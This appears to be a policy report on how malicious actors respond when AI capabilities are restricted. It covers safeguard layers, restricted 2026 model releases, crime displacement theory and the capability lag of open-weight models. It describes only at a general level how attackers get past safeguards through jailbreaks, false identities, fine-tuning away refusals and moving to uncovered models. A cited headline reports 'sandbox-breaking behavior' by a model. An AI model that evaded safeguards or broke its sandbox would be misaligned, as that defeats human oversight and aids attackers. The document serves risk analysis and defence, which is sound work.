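# How malicious actors respond when AI capabilities are restricted

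## What is restricted, and what an attacker can do about it

A capability restriction is any measure that keeps some users from using an AI model's dangerous abilities. Developers and governments mainly restrict help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. People who wanted that help to cause harm may give up, use a model that the restriction does not cover, get the restricted model to help anyway, or turn to another kind of attack. How much harm a restriction prevents depends on which of these they do and how well it works for them.

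Most restrictions fall on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A general-purpose model can do a wide variety of tasks, from writing text and software to producing images. This breadth makes restriction difficult, because harmful and useful tasks often draw on the same ability. A model that finds security flaws for a program's maintainers can also find them for an intruder, and knowledge of pathogens serves both vaccine research and weapons development. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. The companies took this precaution without having shown that anyone had been harmed.

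### Where a restriction can sit

A safeguard is a technical or monitoring measure that a provider uses to enforce a restriction. Safeguards can begin with the training data. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of leading developers, describes how a developer can remove dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it. This is hard to do cleanly because the filter may also remove useful biology, and a model can sometimes infer what is missing from the harmless-looking material that remains.

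In refusal training, the developer trains the model further on examples of declined requests, or rewards it for answers that human raters prefer. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves its ability in place, so an attacker can undo the refusals with more training. An attacker can also get past them with a jailbreak, an input or series of inputs that draws out help the safeguards should have blocked.

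A filter is a program separate from the model, often a classifier (a model that sorts text into permitted and forbidden). It checks the request, the answer or both, and stops the exchange if it finds a forbidden subject. It can block a legitimate scientist or let a dangerous request through, and making one error rarer usually makes the other more common. All member firms of the Frontier Model Forum name both refusal training and filters in their published safety frameworks.

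A filter may miss misuse that isn't apparent in any single message. Account monitoring tracks a user's behaviour over time, and a provider can ban an account that shows a pattern of misuse. It is hard to define a suspicious pattern without invading privacy or catching ordinary researchers. Monitoring also needs records, so Anthropic retains data for 30 days by default for its most capable models, according to its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

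Under trusted access, the provider releases a restricted capability only to vetted users. It checks who the applicants are and what they want the model for, then loosens the safeguards for those it approves. Under withheld release, the provider keeps the model from the public altogether. Many developers have decided in advance which test results would trigger these steps. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) explains that crossing a lower threshold of dangerous ability may limit a model to verified users, and crossing a high one may rule out public release.

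California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act require developers to document and disclose how they manage risk. Zhang finds that governments have so far mostly enforced transparency without prescribing particular safeguards against weapons and cyber misuse. But governments can restrict access directly. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restored access to its Mythos 5 model for a set of US organisations only after the US government had approved this and lifted export controls. A law can also bind a developer's competitors, which the developer's own safeguards cannot do.

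Developers stack these layers because each one sometimes fails. They hope the failures are independent, so that a request that gets past the refusal training still has to pass a filter, and a user who fools the filter still shows up in the account records. If one trick defeats several layers at once, the stack provides much less protection than the same number of independent layers would.

### Three restricted releases in 2026

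In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity abilities, but kept it from general release. A consortium of technology companies got access through an initiative called Project Glasswing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains that companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software came first so that they could strengthen their code before threats emerged. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that the programme had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 by June. By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for a later version, Mythos 5.2, through standing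 verification programmes.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June 2026, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with classifiers added. When a classifier flags a request about certain cybersecurity, biology or chemistry topics, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The user still gets a reply, but without the benefit of Fable's greater ability.

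Anthropic deliberately made the filters broad. Its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), acknowledges that they would catch some harmless requests and says they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. A later Anthropic post, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, says the alternative was to hold the model back until the filters were more precise. Five months later, the filters had become more precise. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. The percentages can't confirm this because they don't show how many of the blocked requests came from people who meant harm.

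OpenAI drew its line through a single subject. On 1 September 2026, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company placed its GPT-6 Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. A model reaches this level, under the definition that OpenAI had published in August, if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, and build working attacks on them, with no human intervention;
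- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from nothing more than a general goal.

OpenAI planned to release Astra soon but reserve its most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model with the same "Critical" cybersecurity rating. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model went first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's access tier for authorised security work such as penetration testing, and that all approved customers of the tier would get access within weeks.

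Neither company presents its restriction as permanent. Anthropic has gradually widened access to its Mythos models, and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives its aim as equipping trusted defenders before attackers use such capabilities at scale. Both restrictions give defenders time, but how much that time helps depends on what attackers can get elsewhere in the meantime.

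### Hosted and open-weight models

Mythos, Fable and Astra are hosted models, meaning they run on computers that the provider or its partners control, and users send requests over the internet. The provider can therefore watch how people use the model, quickly update a filter, cut off an account or shut the service down.

Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. These are the numbers, set in training, that determine the model's behaviour. Users with suitable hardware can then run the model privately and alter it. The developer can no longer see what they do and cannot recall the copies, so the release is irreversible. Zhang treats the release of weights as the decisive boundary on a spectrum that runs from models for a company's internal use to complete publication of weights, data and code. Openness also has real benefits, including wider access for researchers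 and less concentration of power.

Of the layers of restriction described above, a downloaded model keeps only those in its weights. Data left out of its training remains absent unless someone trains the model on it. The model also keeps its refusal training, although a user with modest expertise may be able to remove it with further training. Filters, account bans and vetting don't apply to the downloaded copy because they operate on the developer's servers.

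An uncovered model is a model or specialised tool to which a given restriction does not apply. Many uncovered models are open-weight, but a hosted service with weaker safeguards is also uncovered. These models limit how long any one company's restrictions can be effective. The Frontier Model Forum warns that safeguards on proprietary models may eventually become obsolete if other developers train equally capable models without them. The capability lag is the time between a restricted model reaching a level of ability and an uncovered model reaching it.

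### The four responses

The simplest response is to give up. For example, someone with a grudge asks a chatbot how to break into a former employer's network, is refused, and doesn't pursue it further. Such cases leave almost no trace, so this is the hardest of the four responses to count.

An attacker can also switch to a model the restriction doesn't cover. A ransomware gang that loses its accounts with one provider may move its work to an open-weight model on a rented server. If no such model is good enough yet, an attacker who can wait may put the project off until one is.

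An actor can also try to get the restricted model to help, broadly in two ways. One is a jailbreak, which is meant to get past the model's refusals and filters. The other is disguised access, which hides from the provider who is using the service. The actor uses a false identity, for instance by posing as a security firm, or goes through an intermediary.

The last response is a weapons-domain shift, in which an attacker switches to another kind of attack because the first was restricted. A group that cannot get help with a biological weapon might plan a bombing or a cyberattack instead. The restriction has then prevented one attack and perhaps contributed to another, and its net effect on harm depends on how destructive each would have been.

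An actor may combine these responses or try them in turn. The gang might spend a week on jailbreaks, download an open-weight model when they fail, and return to a fraud it already knows if that model is too weak. The order depends partly on the type of restriction. An actor is likely to try a jailbreak if the model refuses a request, or impersonation if access requires vetting. If the developer has withheld the model from everyone, neither will work, so anyone who wants its abilities must look elsewhere or try to steal it.

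### Who the attackers are

How an actor responds depends on what they have and want. Zhang argues that developers leave their assumptions about attackers vague, and proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Adding the actor's aim gives four rough types.

A novice has little training or money and works alone or nearly alone, so the model has to supply most of what the novice lacks. Novices' motives range from curiosity to a wish to kill. A criminal group wants income. It can buy accounts, hardware and skilled labour, and has no reason to care which model or method brings in the money. A terrorist group wants violence or the attention that violence brings. Its skills and funds vary enormously, and it may be attached to a particular weapon or willing to use whatever works. A state-backed team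 has specialists, equipment and perhaps years to spend, and it usually has an assigned target that it cannot swap for an easier one.

The effect of a restriction on each of them depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. For one actor and one kind of attack, let *p₀* be the actor's chance of success with no AI help, *pₐ* the chance with the best model the restriction doesn't cover, and *pᵣ* the chance with the restricted model at full strength. The restricted model's uplift is *pᵣ − p₀*. The restriction can lower the actor's chance of success by at most *pᵣ − pₐ*, which corresponds to the model's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools allow.

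A restriction can reduce one actor's chances of success much more than another's. In an invented example, a novice's chances are 1% without AI, 3% with an uncovered model and 15% with the restricted one. The uplift is 14 percentage points, and a restriction that holds removes 12 of them. For a state-backed team with chances of 80%, 85% and 90%, the uplift is 10 points and the restriction removes at most 5, so the team remains very likely to succeed. If either actor finds a working jailbreak, the restriction removes little or nothing. A better open-weight model would raise *pₐ* for both, and the novice has more to gain from it.

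Uplift also matters for actors who are not beginners. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Bengio and colleagues report that state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. That finding comes from AI companies' own security analyses, so it probably misses what these groups do with models they run themselves.

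Restrictions mainly delay a capable actor. Specialists who cannot use the best model can do the work by hand, build their own tool or wait for an unrestricted model to catch up, so the attack comes later or costs more. Whether the delay saves anyone depends on what happens during it. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the time to repair flaws that attackers would have exploited. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and its maker, Mozilla, has begun to release fixes. In biology, a delay helps less unless somebody uses it to work on vaccines, detection or control of dangerous materials, all of which take longer than a software update.

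## Displacement: how to tell harm moved from harm prevented

A restriction may move harm elsewhere instead of preventing it, because an attacker who is stopped may do the same harm by another route. Criminologists call this displacement. They have studied it for decades because critics object that locks, street lighting and police patrols only send burglars next door.

### What can move

In 1976 the criminologist Thomas Reppetto listed five kinds of displacement, according to what the offender changes. Each has a rough counterpart in AI misuse:

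- Time: a burglar waits until the patrol has left. An attacker waits until an uncovered model catches up with the restricted one.
- Place: a drug dealer moves to another street. A fraudster moves to an AI provider in another country.
- Target: a thief looks for a house without an alarm. An intruder looks for a company with older software.
- Tactic: a burglar who finds the back alley gated comes in through the front. An intruder plans the same attack with an open-weight model.
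- Kind of crime: a burglar takes up street robbery. An attacker changes weapons, which is a weapons-domain shift.

An attacker who jailbreaks the restricted model keeps using it and gets what they wanted. The restriction has failed, so jailbreaks don't belong on the list.

*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette 2009), a US Department of Justice guide for police, uses "displacement" only for changes that the same offender makes. If police arrest a drug dealer and a newcomer takes over the corner, the guide calls that replacement. The distinction matters for account bans. If a provider bans one ransomware gang and another gang then opens accounts, that is replacement rather than displacement under this definition.

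Displacement can still leave people better off. Guerette calls it benign if the new crimes are fewer or less serious than the old ones, as when robbers turn to petty theft. If police prevent 100 crimes in one district but displace 50 to the next, the total still falls by 50. He calls displacement malign if it makes matters worse, for example by pushing offenders towards more serious crimes.

### Growth that would have happened anyway

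Suppose a company adds filters to its model, and over the next year criminals' use of open-weight models doubles. Some of the growth may come from people the filters blocked. But open-weight models also improve during that year, and more criminals learn to use AI, so part of the growth, perhaps all of it, would have happened without the filters.

After police in Newport News, Virginia, closed a street-corner marijuana market, people claimed that the trade had moved to another market in the city. The closure had not caused that second market. Guerette recounts that a closer look found it was much smaller and sold heroin, and that none of the former marijuana dealers were there.

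Investigators can distinguish displacement from ordinary growth in two ways. They can follow individuals, as they did in Newport News, and see whether the same people turn up elsewhere. They can also compare the places where displaced crime might go with similar places that the measure could not have affected.

### Diffusion of benefits

A restriction can also reduce harm outside the area it covers. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits, and Guerette describes two ways it can happen. In deterrence, offenders hear of a crackdown but don't know how far it extends, so they avoid places where the risk has not changed. In discouragement, they come to believe the crime is no longer worth the effort. A project to prevent shop burglaries may then reduce shoplifting as well.

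Something similar could happen with AI. A fraudster who loses an account might assume that every provider is watching and avoid even services that have no monitoring. A novice refused by one chatbot might conclude that the whole plan is too difficult. Like other cases of giving up, these decisions would leave almost no trace.

### Why offenders accept some substitutes and refuse others

Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, treat offending as a choice shaped by features of the offence, which they call "choice-structuring properties". For a theft, these include the likely payoff, the skill and planning it takes, the risk of arrest and whether the thief must face a victim. An offender who loses one opportunity will accept another if it shares the properties that mattered to them. Someone who steals from unattended cars because it is quick and avoids confrontation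 will probably not start robbing banks.

Guerette predicts displacement from three factors: how motivated offenders are, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and whether suitable opportunities are nearby. He expects career criminals and people who offend for money to be more likely to find a substitute than people who offend casually or in anger. He cautions that researchers have tested few of these predictions directly, though individual cases fit them. When banks in New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell, and researchers found no sign that the offenders had switched to other kinds of robbery.

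From 1970, Britain required steering locks in all new cars. New cars fell from 20.9% of stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but the overall theft rate stayed roughly constant because thieves took older, unprotected cars instead. Older cars were plentiful and served many thieves nearly as well as new ones. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Examine displacement to other targets, tactics and crime types* describes this as one of the few documented cases in which displacement erased most of the gains, at least in the short run.

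Whether a malicious user switches to another AI model probably depends partly on the model's ability, its price, the skill needed to run it and how much of the user's activity the provider can see. A criminal who wants a convincing phishing email can get one from many models and loses little by switching. Someone who needs the best available model to find a flaw in well-defended software may have no adequate substitute. Switching weapons is usually harder than switching models, because it can require new skills and materials and the new weapon may not serve the same aim. A ransomware gang, for example, has no use for a pathogen, but a terrorist group that mainly wants attention may be more flexible. After airports installed metal detectors, terrorists turned to other kinds of attack.

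### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*, developed a measure that relates the crime a project may have displaced to the crime it prevented. The measure needs crime counts from three areas. Area A receives the treatment, such as extra patrols. Area B is a neighbouring area where displaced crime would be likely to go. Area C is a control, similar to A but far enough away that the treatment cannot affect it. With 0 for the period before treatment and 1 for the period after, the weighted displacement quotient is:

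WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Dividing by the control area's count removes the effect of citywide changes, such as a recession. The denominator gives the change in the treated area relative to the control, and the numerator gives the same for the neighbouring area. Bowers and Johnson attribute displacement to a project only if crime fell in the treated area, because otherwise the project had no crime to displace.

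Suppose crime falls from 100 to 60 in A, rises from 50 to 58 in B, and stays at 200 in C. The numerator is 58/200 − 50/200 = 0.04 and the denominator is 60/200 − 100/200 = −0.20, so the quotient is −0.2. The project prevented 40 crimes in A, but 8 reappeared in B, so displacement cancelled a fifth of the gain.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives the standard interpretation of the quotient. A value between 0 and −1 means partial displacement, and a value below −1 means that displacement more than erased the gain. A positive value means that benefits spread to the neighbouring area.

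The control can change the answer completely. If the counts for A and B stay the same but crime in C rises from 200 to 232, an increase of 16%, the quotient becomes 0. Without any project, B would have been expected to grow by 16% too, from 50 to 58, which matches its actual count. None of the growth in B was displacement, and the project did better than it first appeared, because crime in A would otherwise have risen to 116.

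A companion measure, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* calls the total net effect, gives the number of crimes prevented across both areas:

TNE = (A₀ × C₁/C₀ − A₁) + (B₀ × C₁/C₀ − B₁)

It is 32 in the original example and 56 in the version with the growing control. In one real policing project, crime fell from 207 to 110 in the treated area and from 178 to 157 in the neighbouring area, but rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calculates that the project prevented about 131 crimes. It also gives a quotient of 0.411, but these counts yield about 0.26. Both values indicate that benefits spread to the neighbouring area.

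Such results are unreliable when counts are small. *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions* (Wheeler, 2018) explains that the quotient doesn't allow a confidence interval, and offers a statistic that does. It adds the changes in A and B and subtracts the changes in their controls. In the original example this gives −40 + 8 − 0 = −32. If each count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, the standard error is roughly the square root of the sum of all six counts, √668, or about 26. The 95% interval then runs from about 83 fewer crimes to 19 more, so a drop of 32 is compatible with either a large reduction in crime or no effect.

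In an AI version of the quotient, A could be serious cyber misuse of a restricted model, B the same misuse of models the restriction doesn't cover, and C a kind of misuse that no restriction affected. All three are difficult to count. A provider sees only the misuse it detects, and a new filter may change how much it detects. Nobody can count misuse on privately run models. A clean control is also hard to find, because better models and growing numbers of users affect every kind of misuse at the same time, but to different degrees.

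The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* also warns that if B, the neighbouring area, is too large, displaced crime is hard to detect within the area's ordinary total. Uncovered models together have so many users that if a restriction pushed a few dozen dangerous people towards them, the total number of users would barely change.

### How often crime moves

Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means measures that make a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. Many evaluations looked for more than one kind of displacement, so the review covers 572 separate examinations. Guerette reports these results:

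| What might have changed | Examinations | Found displacement | Found diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Kind of crime | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactic | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Displacement was no more common than its opposite. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the amount of crime that moved to other places with the amount the project prevented. On average, when crime did move, less moved than was prevented. Earlier reviews had similar findings. Of 33 studies John Eck reviewed in 1993, only three reported substantial displacement.

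The overall figures are less reassuring for AI than they first appear, because changes of place account for nearly half of the examinations and two-thirds of the cases of diffusion. For every other kind of change, displacement was more common than diffusion. Changes of tactic and of crime are the closest counterparts to changing models and changing weapons. Across the examinations of those two kinds of change, researchers found displacement in 25% and diffusion in 15%, so most still found no displacement.

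The percentages also give a slight shift the same weight as a large one. And evaluators can miss displacement altogether. Guerette notes that offenders may move to a district whose records the evaluators cannot get, or to a crime that is hard to detect, such as internet fraud. Evaluators would have similar trouble tracking someone who moves from a monitored AI service to a private copy of a model.

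### Suicide after Britain changed its gas supply

Suicide prevention researchers also ask whether people turn to another method when a government restricts access to a lethal one. In the early 1960s, domestic gas accounted for about two-fifths of suicides in England and Wales because it contained carbon monoxide. Suppliers gradually made it less toxic.

*Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries. In England and Wales, yearly gas suicides fell from 10.4 per 100,000 people in 1962–63 to 1.75 in 1970–71, while suicides by all methods fell by a third, from 24.15 to 16.15. By subtraction, suicides by other methods rose by 0.65 per 100,000, which offset less than a tenth of the fall in gas suicides. Using data from another study, in which gas suicides fell by 93%, Lim and colleagues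 calculated a larger rise of 28% in suicides by other methods. These estimates suggest quite different amounts of substitution.

Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group, in step with the carbon monoxide content of the gas. He argued that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary organisations could have produced this pattern. Suicides by other methods generally rose, markedly in some groups. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* adds that switching to other methods in England and Wales was most apparent among women and younger men. A population average can therefore hide groups that switched much more than others, and AI users could also differ in this way after a restriction.

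Some of the rise in other methods might have happened anyway. Kreitman and Platt found in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* that suicides by methods other than gas closely followed unemployment between 1955 and 1980, with a correlation of 0.88. Unemployment was rising while the gas became safer. The correlation can't prove that unemployment caused the rise, but unemployment is a plausible cause unrelated to gas.

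Total suicides can be a misleading measure of displacement, as the Netherlands shows. After the country detoxified its gas, gas suicides fell from 14.0 to 0.4 per million, but suicides overall rose by 31% because suicides by other methods rose by about 34 per million. Even if everyone who would have died by gas had died by another method, they would account for less than half of that increase, so something else must have caused most of it. Across all the countries in their review, Lim and colleagues conclude that changes in other methods followed historical trends rather than the reduced availability of a poison.

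This is strong evidence that people don't automatically replace a method they have lost. It applies best to impulsive AI misuse. Lim and colleagues point out that many suicide attempts are impulsive, so an obstacle can outlast the impulse. That may also be true of a novice with a grudge. The evidence applies less well to a ransomware gang or a state-backed team, which plans for months and expects obstacles.

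### Takedowns of attack-for-hire services

Criminal online services called booters are a closer comparison. For a small fee, they carry out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or connection with traffic until it stops working. Like a hosted AI model, a booter provides an ability its customers lack, and they can easily find a competitor by searching online.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) modelled how weekly attacks changed after interventions against these services, using five years of data on one common type of attack and the usage figures that booters published. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Takedowns of single booters preceded significant but short-lived reductions. The effects of wider action lasted longer. Attacks fell for 13 weeks after a large hacking forum closed its booter market, and an FBI-led operation in December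 2018 reduced them by a third for at least ten weeks.

The decline of a third already accounts for much of the displacement, because the researchers counted attacks worldwide, whichever service sold them. If a customer moved from a closed booter to an open one, the count still included their attacks. It would not include a different type of attack or another crime that the customer took up instead.

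*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Collier and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger international operation that began in December 2022 and seized booters' websites in two waves. Over half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, and every booter hit in the second wave returned, typically within two days. The revived sites attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than before. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but the second had little effect, and the overall reduction lasted about six weeks at most.

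The two studies suggest that when customers can easily find an equivalent service, disruption prevents real harm for some weeks before the effect wears off. An AI restriction could prevent less harm, because it usually leaves competing models untouched, whereas police closed many booters at once. It could also prevent more, because booters are much alike, while the best model the restriction doesn't cover may be considerably weaker than the restricted one.

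### How much harm remains

The effect of a restriction on AI depends on how many people choose each response and how much harm they then do. A simple formula can combine these. Take everyone who would have used the capability for harm, and set the harm they would have done without the restriction at 1. Then divide them into four shares that add up to 1:

- *g* give up and do no harm;
- *j* get the restricted model to help anyway, at full effect;
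- *s* switch to another model, which is *e* times as effective for their purpose;
- *d* change to another weapon, which does *h* times as much harm.

Remaining harm = *j* + *s* × *e* + *d* × *h*

Below 1, the restriction has reduced harm. Above 1, it has backfired. The values in the following table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, and nobody has measured them:

| | *g* | *j* | *s* | *e* | *d* | *h* | Remaining harm |
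|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Case 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.12 |

In the first case, half of the attackers switch models and another tenth change weapons. The restriction still prevents two-thirds of the harm, partly because most of those who adapt end up with a less effective model or weapon. In the second case, the same numbers give up and adapt, but three in ten attackers turn to a weapon that does three times the harm, and total harm rises by 12%. With the same shares, the restriction would still have reduced harm if *h*, the new weapon's harm relative to the original, had been below 2.6.

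The formula's results can be converted to displacement quotients. In the first case, the restriction stops 0.9 of the original harm and 0.23 reappears through other models and weapons, so the quotient is −0.23/0.9, or about −0.26. In the second case, 1.02 reappears and the quotient is −1.02/0.9, or about −1.13. A quotient below −1 means that more harm reappears than the restriction stops.

The value of *e* is the attacker's chance of success with the best uncovered model divided by their chance with the restricted one. In the earlier invented example of uplift, *e* is 3/15, or 0.2, for the novice and 85/90, or 0.94, for the state-backed team. An attacker who continues without AI can count as a switcher with an even lower *e*. As uncovered models improve, *e* rises towards 1.

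The shares should reflect harm as well as the number of people. If 99 hobbyists give up and one skilled group switches to an equally good model, *g* is 0.99 by headcount. But if that group would have done nearly all the damage, the restriction has prevented almost none of it. Criminologists face a similar problem when they add burglaries to assaults. In *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights*, Wheeler (2020) estimates the change in each type of crime separately, then combines the estimates using weights for harm.

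The formula also omits the value of the time that a delay gives defenders, and any diffusion of benefits to people who never tried the restricted model. *h* is especially uncertain for rare, catastrophic attacks, where a small error in the estimated probability can outweigh everything else in the sum.

### When an AI case counts as displacement

An attacker's use of an uncovered model is not enough to establish displacement. They may have chosen it because it was free, or because they never considered anything else. Four conditions have to hold:

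1. The actor sought the restricted capability. Account records, attempts to register or messages to accomplices could show this. A criminal who used open-weight models from the start fails this condition, even if a restricted model would have served better.
2. The restriction hindered them. The model refused, the provider closed the account, or the actor could not pass the vetting. If the restricted model gave them what they wanted, they had no obstacle to avoid.
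3. They switched for that reason. A refusal followed within hours by the same request to another model is fairly good evidence, and a message that complains of the refusal is better. A move months later might owe more to price or to a new release.
4. The substitute did harm. The actor must have used the other model or weapon in an attack that caused damage. If they downloaded a model and got nowhere with it, the restriction moved their effort and prevented the harm.

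Investigators can rarely confirm all four. A provider can observe the refusal but usually can't see what the person does afterwards, while those investigating an attack may find the substitute model without knowing about earlier refusals. Establishing displacement in a particular case requires linking the provider's records to the investigators'.

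## Which models and tools are left uncovered, and how capable they are

In the formula for remaining harm, *e* is how much effectiveness an attacker keeps after switching models. It depends on which uncovered models exist and what they can do.

### How a model falls outside a restriction

Restrictions on a hosted model do not apply to open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious. Once one person has altered a model, many others can download the altered copy.

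Some hosted models also have weak safeguards. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, offered its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service for eleven days in July 2026 before publishing the weights. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not block offensive cyber operations or the development of exploits (working attacks on software flaws).

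A provider can also fall outside a restriction because of where it is located. An American export control on a Claude model does not limit what Moonshot, in China, offers its customers. Once a model's weights are public, a company in a third country can also host the model, so its customers don't need their own hardware to run it.

Laws leave further gaps because many of their requirements apply only to models or developers above a certain size. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, even if it publishes the weights. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only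 to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Strong open-weight models can fall below these thresholds. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a little over half the European threshold. The model scores 148 on Epoch's index of general capability, compared with 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, although Epoch's more speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is eleven times higher. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025. That is about a fifth of California's revenue threshold, which Z.ai would pass in 2028 if its revenue kept doubling every year. Europe's threshold is less rigid, because the European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic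 risk on other grounds.

The White House also has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models. It reportedly does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Biological tools

Some uncovered tools are specialised AI models that biologists use for narrow tasks, such as predicting what a genetic change will do or designing new sequences. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) notes that many of these tools are openly available. Developers protect others with licences or vetting, or by leaving dangerous data out of the training. A chatbot's refusals have no effect on someone who runs such a tool directly. The size thresholds in the European and Californian laws don't help much either, because both laws apply to models with broad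 abilities.

The main barrier to using biological tools is expertise, because a user has to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write scripts, interpret technical outputs and connect several tools into a working sequence. A general-purpose AI agent, a model that plans a task and operates other software to complete it, could do much of this work. The Frontier Model Forum cites recent evaluations in which agents could already handle the first steps of choosing and running biological tools. It also warns that agents may be able to rebuild parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open-source software, or bypass safeguards inside the tool.

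Restricting a general-purpose model can therefore make an uncovered biological tool less useful to a novice who would have relied on the model to run it. The restriction has less effect on an expert who can already run the tool by hand, and its effect on novices weakens as open-weight models become better agents. These are expert judgements about where the technology is heading, and the brief does not measure how much closer an agent with such tools would bring anyone to a weapon.

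### The lag in general capability

Epoch AI estimates the capability lag using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model released by then and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

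This test is lenient toward open models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch had required the open model's central estimate to be higher than the leader's, the average lag would be six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which is higher than GPT-5 (August 2025) but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), which scored 153.5.

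The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so by this measure open models have not been steadily catching up. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which also relied on outside data, put the lag at four to eight months and described the gap as narrowing.

Epoch gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. The index also leaves out models without enough public results, which can include the most capable models that closed laboratories hold back. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared private and public benchmarks and found that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor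 of two. Part of that difference may arise because testers who want to keep their questions private often run open models through third-party hosts, which may serve degraded versions.

### The lag in cybersecurity

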